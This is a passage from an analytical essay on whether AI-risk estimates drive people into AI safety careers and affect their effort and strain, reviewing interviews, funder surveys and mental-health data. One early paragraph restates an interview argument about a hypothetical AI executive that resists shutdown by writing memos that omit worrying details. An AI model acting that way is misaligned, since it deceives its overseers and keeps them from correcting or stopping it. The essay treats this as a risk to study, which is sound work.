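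This result counts against the idea that a few pages of argument are enough to change experts' minds. It is weaker evidence about the effects of real familiarity with the arguments, which usually takes months of reading and discussion. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### What Gates told 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates explained some arguments about advanced AI and asked what they thought. Most of the researchers answered a follow-up email five or six months later. AI has changed a lot since, so their forecasts are mainly of historical interest, but few studies record all three of people's beliefs, their interest in alignment work and what they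 later did.

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine learning conference. The other five came from recommendations. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates describes these five as people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful. About 90% of all 97 were men, the median age was roughly 30, and PhD students were the largest category.

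The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, which should have reduced the number of people who took part because they were already worried. The sample was still not representative. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied, and thinks this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money.

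Gates first asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, including those of a scientist or chief executive. About 75% said at some point that this would happen, though many of them expected it to take more than 50 years. Gates then used an imaginary AI chief executive to present two arguments.

The first argument was about alignment. A company might tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing harmful side effects, but such instructions are hard to turn into a mathematical goal. A highly intelligent system might therefore pursue something its designers did not intend, with dangerous results. The second argument was close to instrumental convergence. The AI might notice that its plans fail whenever someone shuts it down, and so try to prevent that. For example, if it needed human approval, it could write a short memo that left out anything that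 might worry the reader.

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the second argument said the same about that one. Common objections were that developers would test systems before releasing them, that someone would solve the problem in the normal course of AI development, and that humans are not perfectly aligned with each other either.

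Researchers who had already heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument than those who hadn't, at just over 60% compared with just over half. Of the 55 who accepted it, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before. These answers also cast doubt on the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard of the problem. Familiarity may help, but a clear explanation seems to have been enough for many people to find the argument reasonable.

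### Did belief lead to interest?

Gates also asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who responded, 13 were potentially interested and three were already doing it. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, find a more specific research question or have some incentive. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

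Among people who answered questions about both the alignment argument and working on alignment, those who accepted the argument were about as likely as the rest to be interested in the work or already doing it (12 of 37, or 32%, compared with 4 of 13, or 31%). In the full sample, the figures were 22% for people who accepted the argument and 10% for those who never called it valid, but Gates had tended not to ask sceptics about working on alignment, to avoid frustrating them.

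The second group had only 13 people, so this is not strong evidence that belief makes no difference. The sceptics Gates did ask may also have been unusually open-minded. Still, the result shows how easily the choice of whom to ask can create a link between belief and willingness. For the second argument, the gap among people who answered both questions was somewhat larger (34% compared with 25%).

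Timelines were more closely related to interest. Researchers who expected AGI sooner were more likely to be interested in alignment work, and nobody who ruled out AGI was interested, although only about five of those people answered. This makes sense, because people have little reason to change research topics over something they never expect to exist. A study of p(doom) and careers should therefore ask about timelines too, or it might mistake an effect of timelines for an effect of risk estimates.

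Gates eventually concluded that the question about working on alignment did not measure sympathy with the arguments very well. Researchers may have taken it as a practical question about whether they were free to take on a new project, what alignment research involved, and whether any of it was close to their existing work. If so, their interest depended largely on whether a suitable project existed. A computer vision researcher could be convinced of the danger and still not know how to work on it.

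### What happened five or six months later

In July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to request permission to share their transcripts and to ask two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects. The other 11, including the five chosen for their opinions about safety, had already given permission and were not contacted again. Of the 86, 82 (95%) replied, so the results depend little on guesses about those who didn't.

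Of the 82 respondents, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take a new action at work. None of the 12 had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interview.

| Answer about working on alignment | Replied to the follow-up | Took a new action at work |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on it | 2 | 0 |
| Potentially interested | 11 | 0 |
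| Not interested | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| No clear answer, or not asked | 41 | 5 (12%) |

People's stated interest seems to be a poor guide to whether they will act. They may say yes to be polite to an interviewer they like, especially one who is paying them. Those who say no may have thought harder about what they would have to give up to change fields, and some may then find a smaller step they can take without doing so.

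However, these numbers are too small to show that interest doesn't predict action. If the two were unrelated, all 12 people who acted would still come from outside the interested group about 15% of the time. If a fifth of interested researchers normally went on to act, there would still be about a 9% chance that none in a group of 11 did. The results are hard to reconcile with a strong link between interest and action within six months, but a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

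The categories may also have contributed. Some people in the "not interested" row told Gates that they already did safety research, but on current problems and not on advanced AI. They could have adjusted an existing project after the conversation much more easily than someone who had to learn a new field. A PhD student seriously considering alignment might have needed more than six months to finish a thesis chapter and find a new supervisor.

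Accepting the arguments didn't clearly predict action either. Nine of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid took a new action (19%), compared with three of the other 35 (9%). But only five of the 46 who had accepted the argument about AI avoiding shutdown did so (11%), compared with seven of the other 36 (19%). These differences are probably noise, since they are small and point in opposite directions.

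Among people who had not accepted the alignment argument, 60% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 45% of those who had accepted it. The first group had more room to change their minds, but the survey did not record the direction of any change. A researcher who became more confident that the danger was exaggerated could truthfully have answered yes.

The best predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their minds. Those who said they had were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), and none of the 19 who said they had not took a new action. A genuine change of mind may matter more than agreement with an argument. The result could also reflect people's wish to be consistent, or a tendency to give encouraging answers both times. Gates and colleagues compared many pairs of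 variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the links they found are probably due to chance.

Gates had no control group of similar researchers who were not interviewed, so the 15% relies on people's own judgement of what caused their actions. They reported this to their interviewer, which may have encouraged some generous answers. One person, who knew what the other answers were, did most of the sorting of interview answers into categories, with only occasional corrections from Gates.

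More importantly for careers, "a new action" could be much smaller than entering the field, such as adding a paragraph about risks to a paper or talking to a colleague. The follow-up had no question about whether anyone had moved into alignment research, and p(doom) was not collected at either point. It therefore gives reason for caution about using stated interest as a proxy for entering the field, but very little information about how often people enter it.

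### Later conversations by Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered experienced machine learning professionals similar conversations, with more emphasis on what they could do next. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held calls with 311 people, lasting 37 minutes on average. Staff explained the risks, discussed research related to the person's expertise and suggested jobs or funding. Many of Gates's interviewees had said they couldn't see how alignment connected to their own work, a problem these calls addressed.

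Arkose reported that 78% of participants said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback straight after that call, so the 78% represents about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. People who found the call useful were probably more likely to give feedback.

The size of the effect also matters. An earlier update from Arkose, based on 86 answers after 161 calls, broke it down:

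- 62% expected the call to speed up their involvement by up to three months.
- 14% expected it to do so by three to twelve months.
- 3.5%, or three people, reported a significant change of direction.

Most of the benefit people reported was therefore doing a little sooner what they might have done anyway. They also made these predictions right after a friendly conversation. Gates's interviewees had said they were interested in alignment right after theirs, but in the follow-up they reported no new action.

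The two groups are not quite comparable. People who booked a call with Arkose knew the call was about AI safety, and only 2.3% of those Arkose contacted responded. Those who booked were presumably much closer to the field already, so their intentions may have been more reliable. Arkose asked participants again after six months, but when a reader asked about career changes, it cited privacy and did not share individual cases. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding.

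## What do people in the field say drew them in?

Gates's follow-up suggests that people's stated interest in alignment poorly predicts whether they will act on it. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, asked people who already did the work, or were close to it, how they got there. Respondents often named student groups, career advice, conferences and books. These answers help explain how people enter the field, but they are weak evidence about p(doom), because a group or a book can change much more about a person than their estimate of the risk.

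### What respondents named

Both surveys covered people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so some respondents were more concerned with pandemics than with AI. The 2020 survey was by invitation only. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most invitations went to people whose careers the funder or its advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good. Of the 242 people invited, 217 took part. Each received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

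Respondents first briefly described how they had got involved. They then brainstormed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and chose the four most important items. They did this before seeing any list of organisations, and could give answers as different as "my mom" and "80,000 Hours".

The 2023 survey was similar. In it, 329 people named the top four influences on their current career, again without a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports their answers.

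| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers | 6 | 2% |

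Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which makes grants to bring more people into the field. In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

Respondents could each name four influences, so the 25% for university groups doesn't mean that these groups were the main reason a quarter of them entered the field. The table also leaves out most influences unrelated to EA or AI safety. In the 2020 results, only 45–50% of the 867 top factors respondents listed were clearly connected to EA or related ideas. Many of the rest were things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament. One would expect this if upbringing and personality affect who enters the field, whatever people later come to believe about AI.

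### Did these influences work by raising p(doom)?

Two researchers could both answer "university group" when the survey asks what drew them into the field, even though only one of them changed their risk estimate there. One might have joined the group thinking AI was harmless, read the arguments with other members, and ended up with a p(doom) of 20%. The other might have arrived with a p(doom) of 20%, unaware that anyone worked on the problem, and then met a researcher who offered an internship.

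The same is true of books. Respondents mentioned Peter Singer's writing slightly more often than Nick Bostrom's. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about the dangers of advanced AI, while Singer is best known for arguing that people in rich countries should do far more for the global poor. Reading Singer is unlikely to raise anyone's p(doom), but it could make them want a career that helps strangers, which might lead them to AI safety if they later came to think the risk was serious.

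Among the specific influences that people listed in the 2020 survey, Rose attributes roughly 30% of the credit to direct interactions with particular people, 15% to books, blogs and other content, and 40% to organisations. People often hear the arguments from their friends, so these figures don't show that friends and advisers matter more than arguments.

Bergal also published career histories from people whose work seemed especially valuable. Three of them show how beliefs, money and social contact can combine.

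Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, gives the clearest description of a belief affecting a career. He says that *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risks, "convinced me that AI was the most pressing x-risk" and that he should work on it immediately. But Kidd ranked his university's EA group above the book. The group introduced him to AI safety, gave him a community whose values he shared, and let him gain experience running projects. Even his comment about the book concerns how AI compares with other risks, so someone could agree with it whether their p(doom) was 3% or 60%.

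Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. He still worried about whether moving into the field was financially responsible and how it would affect his career stability. Personal grants settled the matter because, with them, "there was no excuse anymore". He lists the grants, MATS and several people who encouraged him among the things that mattered most, but not the book. If people tend to forget or take for granted what first worried them, surveys like these will understate the role of beliefs.

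Neel Nanda had expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". An adviser at 80,000 Hours suggested gathering information instead of trying to be certain about a lifelong career, and introduced Nanda to people in the field. Nanda nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of safety internships. One seemed "kind of useless" in terms of impact, and another was a poor fit. Even so, the year made safety work feel like something Nanda could do, with "realistic job options". Anthropic then offered Nanda a job. A good mentor and a suitable research area made it easy to stay in the field.

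Nanda doesn't mention a probability in the career history, so it's impossible to tell whether Nanda's public estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction came before the internships or developed during them. Nanda does describe a growing sense of being able to help, which is closer to a belief about tractability.

These stories are not a fair sample, because Bergal chose the people and calls the selection cherry-picked to some extent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarized most of the histories.

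### Reasons to discount the answers

The 60% figure calls for the most caution. Coefficient Giving was asking about its own grants, and it found some respondents through the organisations it was funding. If half the sample came through those organisations, and 90% of that half named one of them but only 30% of the other half did, the overall figure would still be 60%. Nobody has published the real breakdown. Bergal acknowledges the problem and says the team tries to correct for some of it when using the data.

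Respondents also knew who was asking, which can matter a lot when the questionnaire supplies the options. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among influences when respondents rated or chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they wrote their own answers. The survey was not anonymous to the funder, and its staff suggested mostly ignoring their own high ranking. The 2023 table relies on answers that people wrote themselves, so it should be less affected. Even so, respondents might have thought of EA organisations more readily than they would have in a conversation with a stranger.

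People may not know why they changed careers. Respondents to the 2020 survey had to compare their lives with those of similar people who had taken a different path, which is hard to do accurately. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves: they named an organisation, piece of writing or group as one of the most important factors in their lives, but chose a different one instead when selecting from the list. Someone who now works on AI risk may also remember a book about AI more easily than a friend who made the work seem fun.

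The surveys also leave out people who encountered the same influences but didn't enter the field. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". If 20 people in the field name a student group, the significance of that number depends greatly on whether 100 or 10,000 students went to its meetings, and also on how many of the others would have joined the field if the group hadn't put them off.

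A related problem is that some influences are most common among people who were likely to succeed anyway. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford received 40–55% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA groups, and 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Students at these universities have an advantage in competing for jobs and are more likely to know a funder's advisers, so their groups would probably do well in such a survey even if the groups changed few careers.

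The results are also dated, because the 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and had trained few people. Bergal thinks newcomers are now more likely to encounter AI safety without going through EA first.

### Can anyone influence these careers?

Bergal argues that the surveys are informative despite these flaws. The same kinds of programme appear repeatedly in people's answers, and many individual accounts describe a specific event that led to the next step. Bergal concludes that fairly simple efforts, such as workshops and student groups, reliably change what some people work on, even though careers also depend on chance meetings, family circumstances and which jobs happen to be open.

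Bergal suspects that in-person events are effective because they get people who have been thinking about AI risk in a detached way online to seriously consider changing careers. This could happen without any change in their p(doom), for example if they make friends at a workshop who have already changed careers.

Politeness to a funder is unlikely to explain all of these answers. Dozens of people named university groups without being shown a list, and the career histories include details, such as who recommended whom for a job, that don't depend on people remembering their motives correctly. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that personal contact and programmes affect some careers. They are much weaker evidence of how many, because someone helped by a workshop might otherwise have entered the field a year later by another route. Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work,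 also has a professional interest in the conclusion.

Influencing people's careers does not guarantee that they will work on safety, either. One reader replied that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is partly right, some people who took the danger seriously responded by building advanced AI. Bergal accepts that recruitment can do harm but thinks the benefits have been substantially larger.

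### What people trying to enter the field want

Surveys of people hoping to enter the field provide more evidence about their obstacles than their motives. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people start safety careers, asked people interested in the field what they needed. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares the answers of people in industry and academia, with 65 to 120 responses depending on the question. Academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas. People in industry cared more about jobs, internships, fellowships and funding, and about whether the work would look good to employers.

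The people who reported these needs were already interested in AI safety. One of the survey's organisers roughly estimated that about half of them came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The organiser also recalled that a substantial fraction wanted help that already existed but hadn't heard about it. A link to the right programme might help them more than another argument about extinction.

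The same analysis covers 61 responses to a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The vast majority of respondents planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards, and only two planned to seek funding. Like the expressions of interest that Gates recorded, these plans don't show what people went on to do.

The more recent *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 people who were making serious efforts to enter the field and had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology. Asked about their motives, they described concern about catastrophic risks, a wish to use their experience on problems that matter, and a sense of responsibility strengthened by parenthood or closeness to the technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

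Worry about catastrophe is therefore part of what these people say drives them. But the interviewers don't report how many gave each reason or how likely anyone thought catastrophe was. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article about careers in AI safety, which would have attracted people who already felt strongly about the subject. Five interviewees across the project also pointed to a more practical cause, saying that public discussion of AI risk had grown at the same time as upheaval in government, non-profit and technology jobs left experienced people looking for meaningful work.

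Motivation was often not enough to get a job in the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single position, and one senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Like the job shortage in the 2019 EA Survey, these hiring barriers could hide an effect of p(doom) on motivation.

### Two anecdotes about ordinary reasons

A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving gave three reasons for taking that job: it was the only AI safety job available at the time, the colleagues seemed impressive, and the grantmaker was running out of savings and needed to pay rent. This is one person's account. The grantmaker already wanted to work on AI safety, so income and colleagues explain the choice of job better than the choice of field.

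A second anecdote is unusual because it includes both a career change and a risk estimate. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) describes moving to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years in robotics. Irpan wanted a change and was curious whether switching fields would work. Irpan also found it interesting to work out how to create agents that choose good actions, and safety research had become less theoretical and a better match for Irpan's skills.

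Irpan was worried about AI too, and doubted that current methods of supervision would work on systems more capable than people. But Irpan estimated the chance of each step towards disaster, such as AI developing goals and then successfully seeking power, and arrived at a p(doom) of about 2%, lower than any answer in the 2026 summit survey. Irpan thought a 2% risk was worth working on, but denied having calculated the expected value of the move, and planned to reconsider if progress in AI stalled.

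## Do high estimates go with more effort or with more strain?

Believing that catastrophe is likely could make people work harder, wear them out, or do one and then the other. No published survey seems to compare AI safety workers' risk estimates with their effort or their strain. The best evidence on strain is the 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking. Many of its respondents were struggling, but they worked on several causes, and the published results don't show whether the people with the highest risk estimates struggled most.

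### What Greenberg's team found

Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the EA Forum, a discussion site, which listed AI safety, existential risk, climate change, animal welfare and global health. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that about 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people stopped partway. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

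They chose the difficulties they had experienced from a list, and the median respondent chose six.

| Difficulty | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
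| Fear of death | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said the difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the more typical problem as "chronic strain". People could still function, but found it hard to rest, stay motivated and set limits on their work.

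The list probably prompted people to mention some fairly minor problems. While 22% chose fear of death from the list, only about 9% brought it up when describing their difficulties in their own words, and only about 13% brought up loneliness or relationship problems.

In the 45% figure, someone who considered going from 60 hours a week to 50 counts the same as someone who considered leaving the field. A few respondents may also have been former workers describing a decision they had already made and acted on. A survey about psychological difficulties will also appeal most to people who have them. If people who had considered cutting back or leaving were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 29%.

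On at least one question, respondents could report only harm. It asked how difficult the work had been for their mental health, with answers from not at all to a lot. A couple of respondents pointed out that they had no way to say the work had helped, although hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems before they started.

### No breakdown by cause or risk estimate

Neither the podcast nor its written summary splits the results by cause or by risk estimate. Clearer Thinking promised to share what it learned, but no fuller report or dataset seems to be public. Every percentage therefore combines answers from alignment researchers who expect extinction with answers from people working on other causes, such as better chicken farming.

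A breakdown by cause would be useful even without risk estimates. People who work on animal welfare also think about suffering on an enormous scale, and may feel just as guilty about taking a weekend off, but their work doesn't require them to expect human extinction. If they were as strained as AI safety workers, p(doom) would be a less likely explanation for the strain. But the sample has only 20 AI safety workers and 60 others, so a gap would have to be at least about 25 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

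The 2022 EA Survey offers a rough substitute. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by members of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, reports that most respondents thought their involvement in EA had been neutral or good for their mental health. David Moss of Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between people focused on long-term causes, which include AI risk, and people focused on nearer-term ones. He also found none between more and less engaged respondents.

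This is some evidence against the idea that caring about AI risk does large damage to most people's mental health. But the question was about EA, not a job, and someone can prioritise the long term with a p(doom) of 1%. People who had a bad time in EA were also more likely to have left before the survey. The community health team adds that answers may be different now because concern about existential risk has grown since then.

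### Trouble switching off could mean several things

Trouble switching off, the most common difficulty in Greenberg's survey, is one of the hardest to interpret. It could mean that a researcher spends their evenings on experiments and gets more done as a result. It could also mean that they stop work at five and read alarming AI news until midnight, which adds nothing to their output, or that they work 60-hour weeks but are too tired to think clearly.

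Greenberg describes productivity as time multiplied by efficiency multiplied by the importance of the work. If someone goes from 45 to 60 hours a week and their efficiency falls by a quarter, their effort measured in hours rises by a third, but their output stays the same, since 60 × 0.75 = 45. The published results include neither hours nor output.

The 52% who said their effectiveness had suffered were presumably comparing themselves with how well they would work without these difficulties, not with less worried colleagues. Someone could therefore truthfully report that stress was hurting their work while still getting more done than those colleagues. For example, if a strong sense of danger makes someone 30% more productive and the resulting stress then reduces their output by 10%, they are still 17% more productive than they would be without either (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17).

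The timing of a survey can also affect its results. One respondent described swinging between working "as hard as possible" and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Therapists told Rodriguez that such cycles become more common the longer people work on these problems. A survey might find the respondent working extremely hard in March and barely working in May, with the same p(doom) in both months.

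Rodriguez says that much of her motivation comes from fear of disappointing others or being judged by them, and she finds it hard to let go of the idea that fear and guilt will keep her working. Greenberg accepts that harsh self-criticism often produces results, but thinks it does a lot of psychological harm and can end in burnout. If Greenberg is right, a frightening risk estimate could make researchers work harder this year but more likely to quit later. That is plausible, but it is based on Greenberg's general knowledge of psychology, not on the survey.

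### Is AI safety unusually stressful?

People disagree about whether the prospect of catastrophe causes this strain or whether AI safety is just another demanding career.

The work probably has burdens of its own. Rodriguez mentions having to decide whether to have children when the next few years might be the most important of one's career, and having friends and relatives who don't see the danger. Some people also fear that they are wrong about AI and have wasted their careers. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field argues that some of their problems are highly specific to it. A therapist is well placed to notice such patterns but sees only people who seek help, so it is hard to know how common the problems are.

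*Knowing too much alone* compares AI safety researchers to climate scientists, whose distress is said to grow as evidence accumulates while few people around them can discuss that distress without dismissing it or making it worse. The author knows of no study of this in AI safety and admits to "reasoning mostly by analogy".

A commenter on the EA Forum, zsolt kelly bene, thinks ordinary pressures such as long hours, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers explain much of the strain. Early-career academics face the same pressures and report similar problems. The commenter also points out that it is flattering to blame distress on the importance of one's work, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. Greenberg's account gives some support to the ordinary explanation, because he describes a risk that people compete over who can push themselves hardest, thinking the community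 will admire them for it.

Another commenter replied that AI safety is comparatively well funded and lacks academia's poor pay and job insecurity. On this view, similar levels of distress in the two fields suggest that something else, such as the prospect of catastrophe, is adding to the distress in AI safety.

But many jobs in AI safety are insecure. The comparison's author cites an estimate of about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff at self-described AI safety organisations in 2025, and a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Fellowships are short, but if each were full-time and lasted three months, they would add up to roughly 500 to 625 people at any one time, about half the number of staff. In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, a lack of well-paid local jobs ranked as the biggest barrier. So it is hard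 to defend the claim that AI safety workers are free of academia's pressures, at least for people early in their careers.

### How well does the comparison with academia hold up?

The commenter used OpenAI's AI model GPT to find figures for academics. Three of the figures come from two sources that are closely relevant to the dispute. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) combined studies of PhD students. The journal Nature surveyed more than 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD) in June and July 2020.

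| Greenberg's survey | Figure for academics | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns | A concern is not always a current problem |
| 60% had imposter syndrome | 42% of students in one study often had such thoughts | "Often" is a stricter test |
| 54% had anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms (Satinsky and colleagues) | Worry is much broader than clinical symptoms |
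| 29% had hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression (Satinsky and colleagues) | Choosing an item from a list is not a symptom test |
| 32% had loneliness or isolation | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely or very severely lonely | Stricter test, and the pandemic |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research over work-related mental health (Nature) | Nature did not count cutting back, and asked during the pandemic |

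The figures for leaving look the most similar, but the pandemic probably raised Nature's figure. Six in ten postdocs thought the pandemic had worsened their career prospects. Nature's *Postdocs in their thirties tire of putting life on hold* reports that postdocs were generally more optimistic about jobs by the time of the journal's next survey.

Still, many academics consider leaving in normal times. Times Higher Education's *Academic careers recommended by just one in six postdocs* (2024) reports that 46% of 660 early and mid-career health academics in Australia were thinking about leaving. Research Professional News' *Majority of junior-level academics are thinking about quitting, survey finds* describes a 2023 survey of 11,371 academics in Germany, most of whom were seriously considering leaving their jobs. These surveys covered leaving for any reason, not just mental health, so they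 may include people who wanted better pay, but they make it hard to argue that 45% is unusually high.

Anxiety and depression are harder to compare, because studies of academics differ so much that AI safety can look better or worse than academia depending on the study chosen. Across the studies that Satinsky and colleagues combined, the share of PhD students with clinically significant symptoms ranged from 10% to 47% for depression and from 4% to 49% for anxiety. In *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students*, which covers 1,265 students at a university in Barcelona, 46.5% passed the threshold for symptoms of depression and 40.6% passed it for anxiety.

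The fairest comparison would give both groups the same clinical questionnaires. Greenberg's team checked for anxiety and depressive disorders and found very few, whereas Satinsky and colleagues found clinically significant depression symptoms in 24% of PhD students. Greenberg's respondents may therefore have been in better mental health, but the published accounts don't say how many cases the team found or what threshold it used. Screening questionnaires like those used with PhD students also identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do.

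Workers in general are another useful comparison. TELUS Health (2026), which provides health services to employers, found that 32% of Australian workers felt isolated and 28% felt depressed in early 2026, almost the same as in Greenberg's survey. Anxiety was lower among the Australian workers (35%), as was the share who said their mental health was harming their productivity (32%). If the gaps are real, people in high-impact jobs are more anxious than most workers but not more isolated or depressed. Differences in wording and recruitment could also produce gaps of this size.

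AI safety researchers and academics could be equally distressed for different reasons, so a perfect match between the two groups would not settle the dispute. To find the cause, researchers need to compare people within the field. *How Work Affects the Mental Health of Postdocs?* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison among 6,656 full-time academic postdocs in Nature's 2020 survey. Long hours, frequent overtime and job insecurity went with more mental health problems, while support from a mentor, autonomy and rewards went with fewer. The data come from a single survey, so they can't prove that the working conditions caused the problems.

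A similar study of AI safety could compare strain among people who have the same p(doom) but different contracts, and vice versa. If strain varied mainly with the contract, that would favour the ordinary explanation. Following people over time would also help. CAPS's *All is not well with Canada’s postdoctoral scholars* cites research showing that Swedish PhD students' need for mental health medication rises by 40% towards the end of their programme. No comparable figure exists for people who enter AI safety.

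Ordinary working conditions probably explain much of the strain, since AI safety researchers face conditions that are linked to poor mental health in other fields. Current evidence is too weak to show how much the fear of catastrophe adds.

### One belief could cause both motivation and anxiety

Another reader on the EA Forum argued that the belief that makes people in the field work hard also causes their stress. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping has reason to change careers and work long hours, but also to worry.

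A simple model shows what this would mean for a survey. Let *s* be how much a person thinks depends on their work. Motivation adds *as* to their output. Their strain is *bs* + *u*, where *u* stands for everything else that wears them down, such as a bad manager. If each unit of strain costs *c* units of output, then

output = *as* − *c*(*bs* + *u*) = (*a* − *bc*)*s* − *cu*.

Higher stakes raise output as long as *a* is greater than *bc*. Strain always lowers output in this model, so relieving it while leaving *s* unchanged would increase output. A survey could still find that the most strained people get the most done, because they are often the people who think the most is at stake.

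The model therefore predicts that therapy, rest or a better manager could reduce strain without reducing motivation, while persuading people that AI isn't dangerous would reduce both. Greenberg proposes imagining a dial that controls one's fear. Rodriguez would turn hers down a long way but not to zero, which suggests she thinks most of her fear doesn't help her work.

Stakes in this sense differ from p(doom). Fear probably depends mostly on how likely catastrophe seems, while the motive to work also depends on tractability. If tractability shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, the motive weakens once *p* passes 50%, while fear keeps growing. Researchers with moderate estimates could then show both effort and strain, while those with very high estimates show only strain.

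The therapists Rodriguez interviewed describe people similar to this last group, who become hopeless as they realise the problem is harder than they thought. The 29% who reported hopelessness or depression can't be used to estimate the group's size, because Clearer Thinking combined hopelessness and depression in one item. Someone who was depressed after a divorce but optimistic about alignment would be counted too.

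Evidence for the shared-cause argument is thin. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* reports that these researchers generally have high job satisfaction and intrinsic motivation but also disproportionate distress. Motivation and distress can therefore coexist, though presumably few of these researchers think they are preventing human extinction. Temperament is another possible shared cause, since AE Studio found that alignment researchers scored unusually high on neuroticism.

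### How much work does the field lose?

One EA Forum writer asked Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, to estimate how much productivity AI safety loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7% of the workforce's total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's report but found the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

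This is a rough calculation. The closest figure in Greenberg's survey is the 52% who said their effectiveness had suffered at least moderately, and nobody knows how much output people lose to a "moderate" effect. If those people each lost 5% of their output and everyone else lost nothing, the total loss would be 2.6%. If they each lost 25%, it would be 13%. Different interpretations of "moderate" could therefore account for nearly all of the model's range. The survey also covered other causes and attracted people with difficulties, so applying its results to all of AI safety adds uncertainty.

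Rethink Wellbeing, which runs a mental health programme for people in EA, gives a much higher estimate: unmet mental health needs could reduce productivity by up to 35%. The two estimates may be compatible, because 35% is an upper limit for people who are struggling and 6–7% is an average across the field. If a fifth of the workforce lost 35% of their output, the average loss would be 7%. Participants also reported productivity gains equivalent to about eight extra working hours a week. They had sought help, so they probably had more to gain than most, and people who have just finished a programme may overrate its benefits.

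These figures measure work lost to poor mental health from any cause and exclude the extra work people do because they are worried about AI, so they are not estimates of how a high p(doom) affects output.

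## Who is still in the field after a training programme?

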